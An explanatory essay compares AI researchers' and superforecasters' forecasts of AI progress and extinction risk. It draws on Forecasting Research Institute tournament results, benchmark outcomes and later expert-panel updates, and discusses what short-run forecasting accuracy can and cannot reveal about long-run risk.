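The newest large survey asked AI researchers about their worries instead of probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, 2026) and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* both discuss it, and the latter reports that about 3% of researchers raised existential risk. More researchers worried about controlling future AI, and more still about present-day uses and harms. AI Impacts says the survey was 53% larger than its own but had a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts has a stake in the comparison, but the low response rate is still a weakness.

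The 3% is a share of researchers, while the 5% is the probability of extinction that the typical researcher gave when asked for one. Someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still mention misinformation when asked what worries them, so the two surveys don't contradict each other, though headlines based on them could easily do so.

### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, specialists in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters ended with a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts' median was 3%.

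By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than there was, but the experts were less wrong:

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
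|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. A reader who started at even odds and multiplied the four ratios would reach odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are far from independent. If they count as one observation, the odds are nearer 3 to 1.

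Optimism helped the experts on AI, but they may deserve little credit for it, because specialists may simply expect a lot from the technologies in their field. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

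Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which makes it hard to do better than predicting that things will continue as they are. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though it still did not beat the trend formula. This improvement means people's errors were at least partly independent.

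### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

The tournament closed just before ChatGPT came out, so its participants may have been unlucky in their timing. Later forecasts show whether people adjusted.

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, which meant the 2040s at the earliest. By November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, produced with AI. The survey question specified no further human input, and some AI proofs may not meet that condition, but the forecast still looks about two decades too late.

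A forecaster who expects little to change can have a good overall record and still do badly on AI. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The no-change formula did well across the tournament as a whole, but someone who applied it to Tier 4 in July 2025 would have been wrong by more than 90 percentage points 14 months later.

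The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel, LEAP, that answers new questions every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy institutes, plus 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI's progress on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times human experts on software tasks and finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey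 had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and closed over four fifths of the gap between the April record and the experts' forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

Superforecasters have moved further than experts since 2025 towards expecting AI to have a large impact, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. We would hope to see a larger shift from the group that had been more mistaken, if it had recognised its errors.

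The errors in 2022, 2023 and 2026 were all underestimates, so there is some reason to expect faster progress on AI benchmarks than the median forecast. But benchmark scores are easier to improve than hospitals or factories, so the same correction may not apply to forecasts about AI's effects on the economy.

### From short-run accuracy to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The organisers therefore couldn't use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, which they had hoped to do.

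The most accurate participants didn't lean towards high or low estimates of extinction risk, so consulting only them wouldn't tell a reader whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth. This doesn't mean that accurate forecasters are bad at judging that risk, since nobody can score those estimates yet. The test was also weak, because most participants were about equally skilled, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

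Skill at one kind of question also may not carry over to the other. People get better at forecasting when they find out that they were wrong, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody has had such practice with human extinction. Small probabilities are also hard to express. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment from the tournament's research in which members of the public estimated existential risk from AI. The answers differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Experts may be less easily swayed, but even a much smaller effect could produce the roughly eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

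Waiting won't settle the disagreement either. Both groups thought humanity would very likely survive to 2100, so survival would favour the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk over the AI experts' estimate by a factor of only 1.03. It would take more than 100 independent centuries of survival to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

Short-run forecasts can still test part of a long-run argument. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that anyone will build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity by 2100, and a 4% chance that it would then cause extinction. Multiplying the two gives a 0.4% chance of extinction, close to the superforecasters' median. If the forecaster sees rapid progress and raises the first number to 80%, the total becomes 3.2%, close to the AI experts' median, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their view of how dangerous such AI would be.

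People who thought the risk from AI was low because they doubted AI would become powerful have a strong reason to raise their estimate if they underestimated its progress. Benchmark results showing that progress should matter little to people who expected powerful AI but trusted humans to control it. Evidence about whether humans can control it has to come from elsewhere, such as safety tests on more capable models.

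The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance in 2022, and experts gave it 9%.
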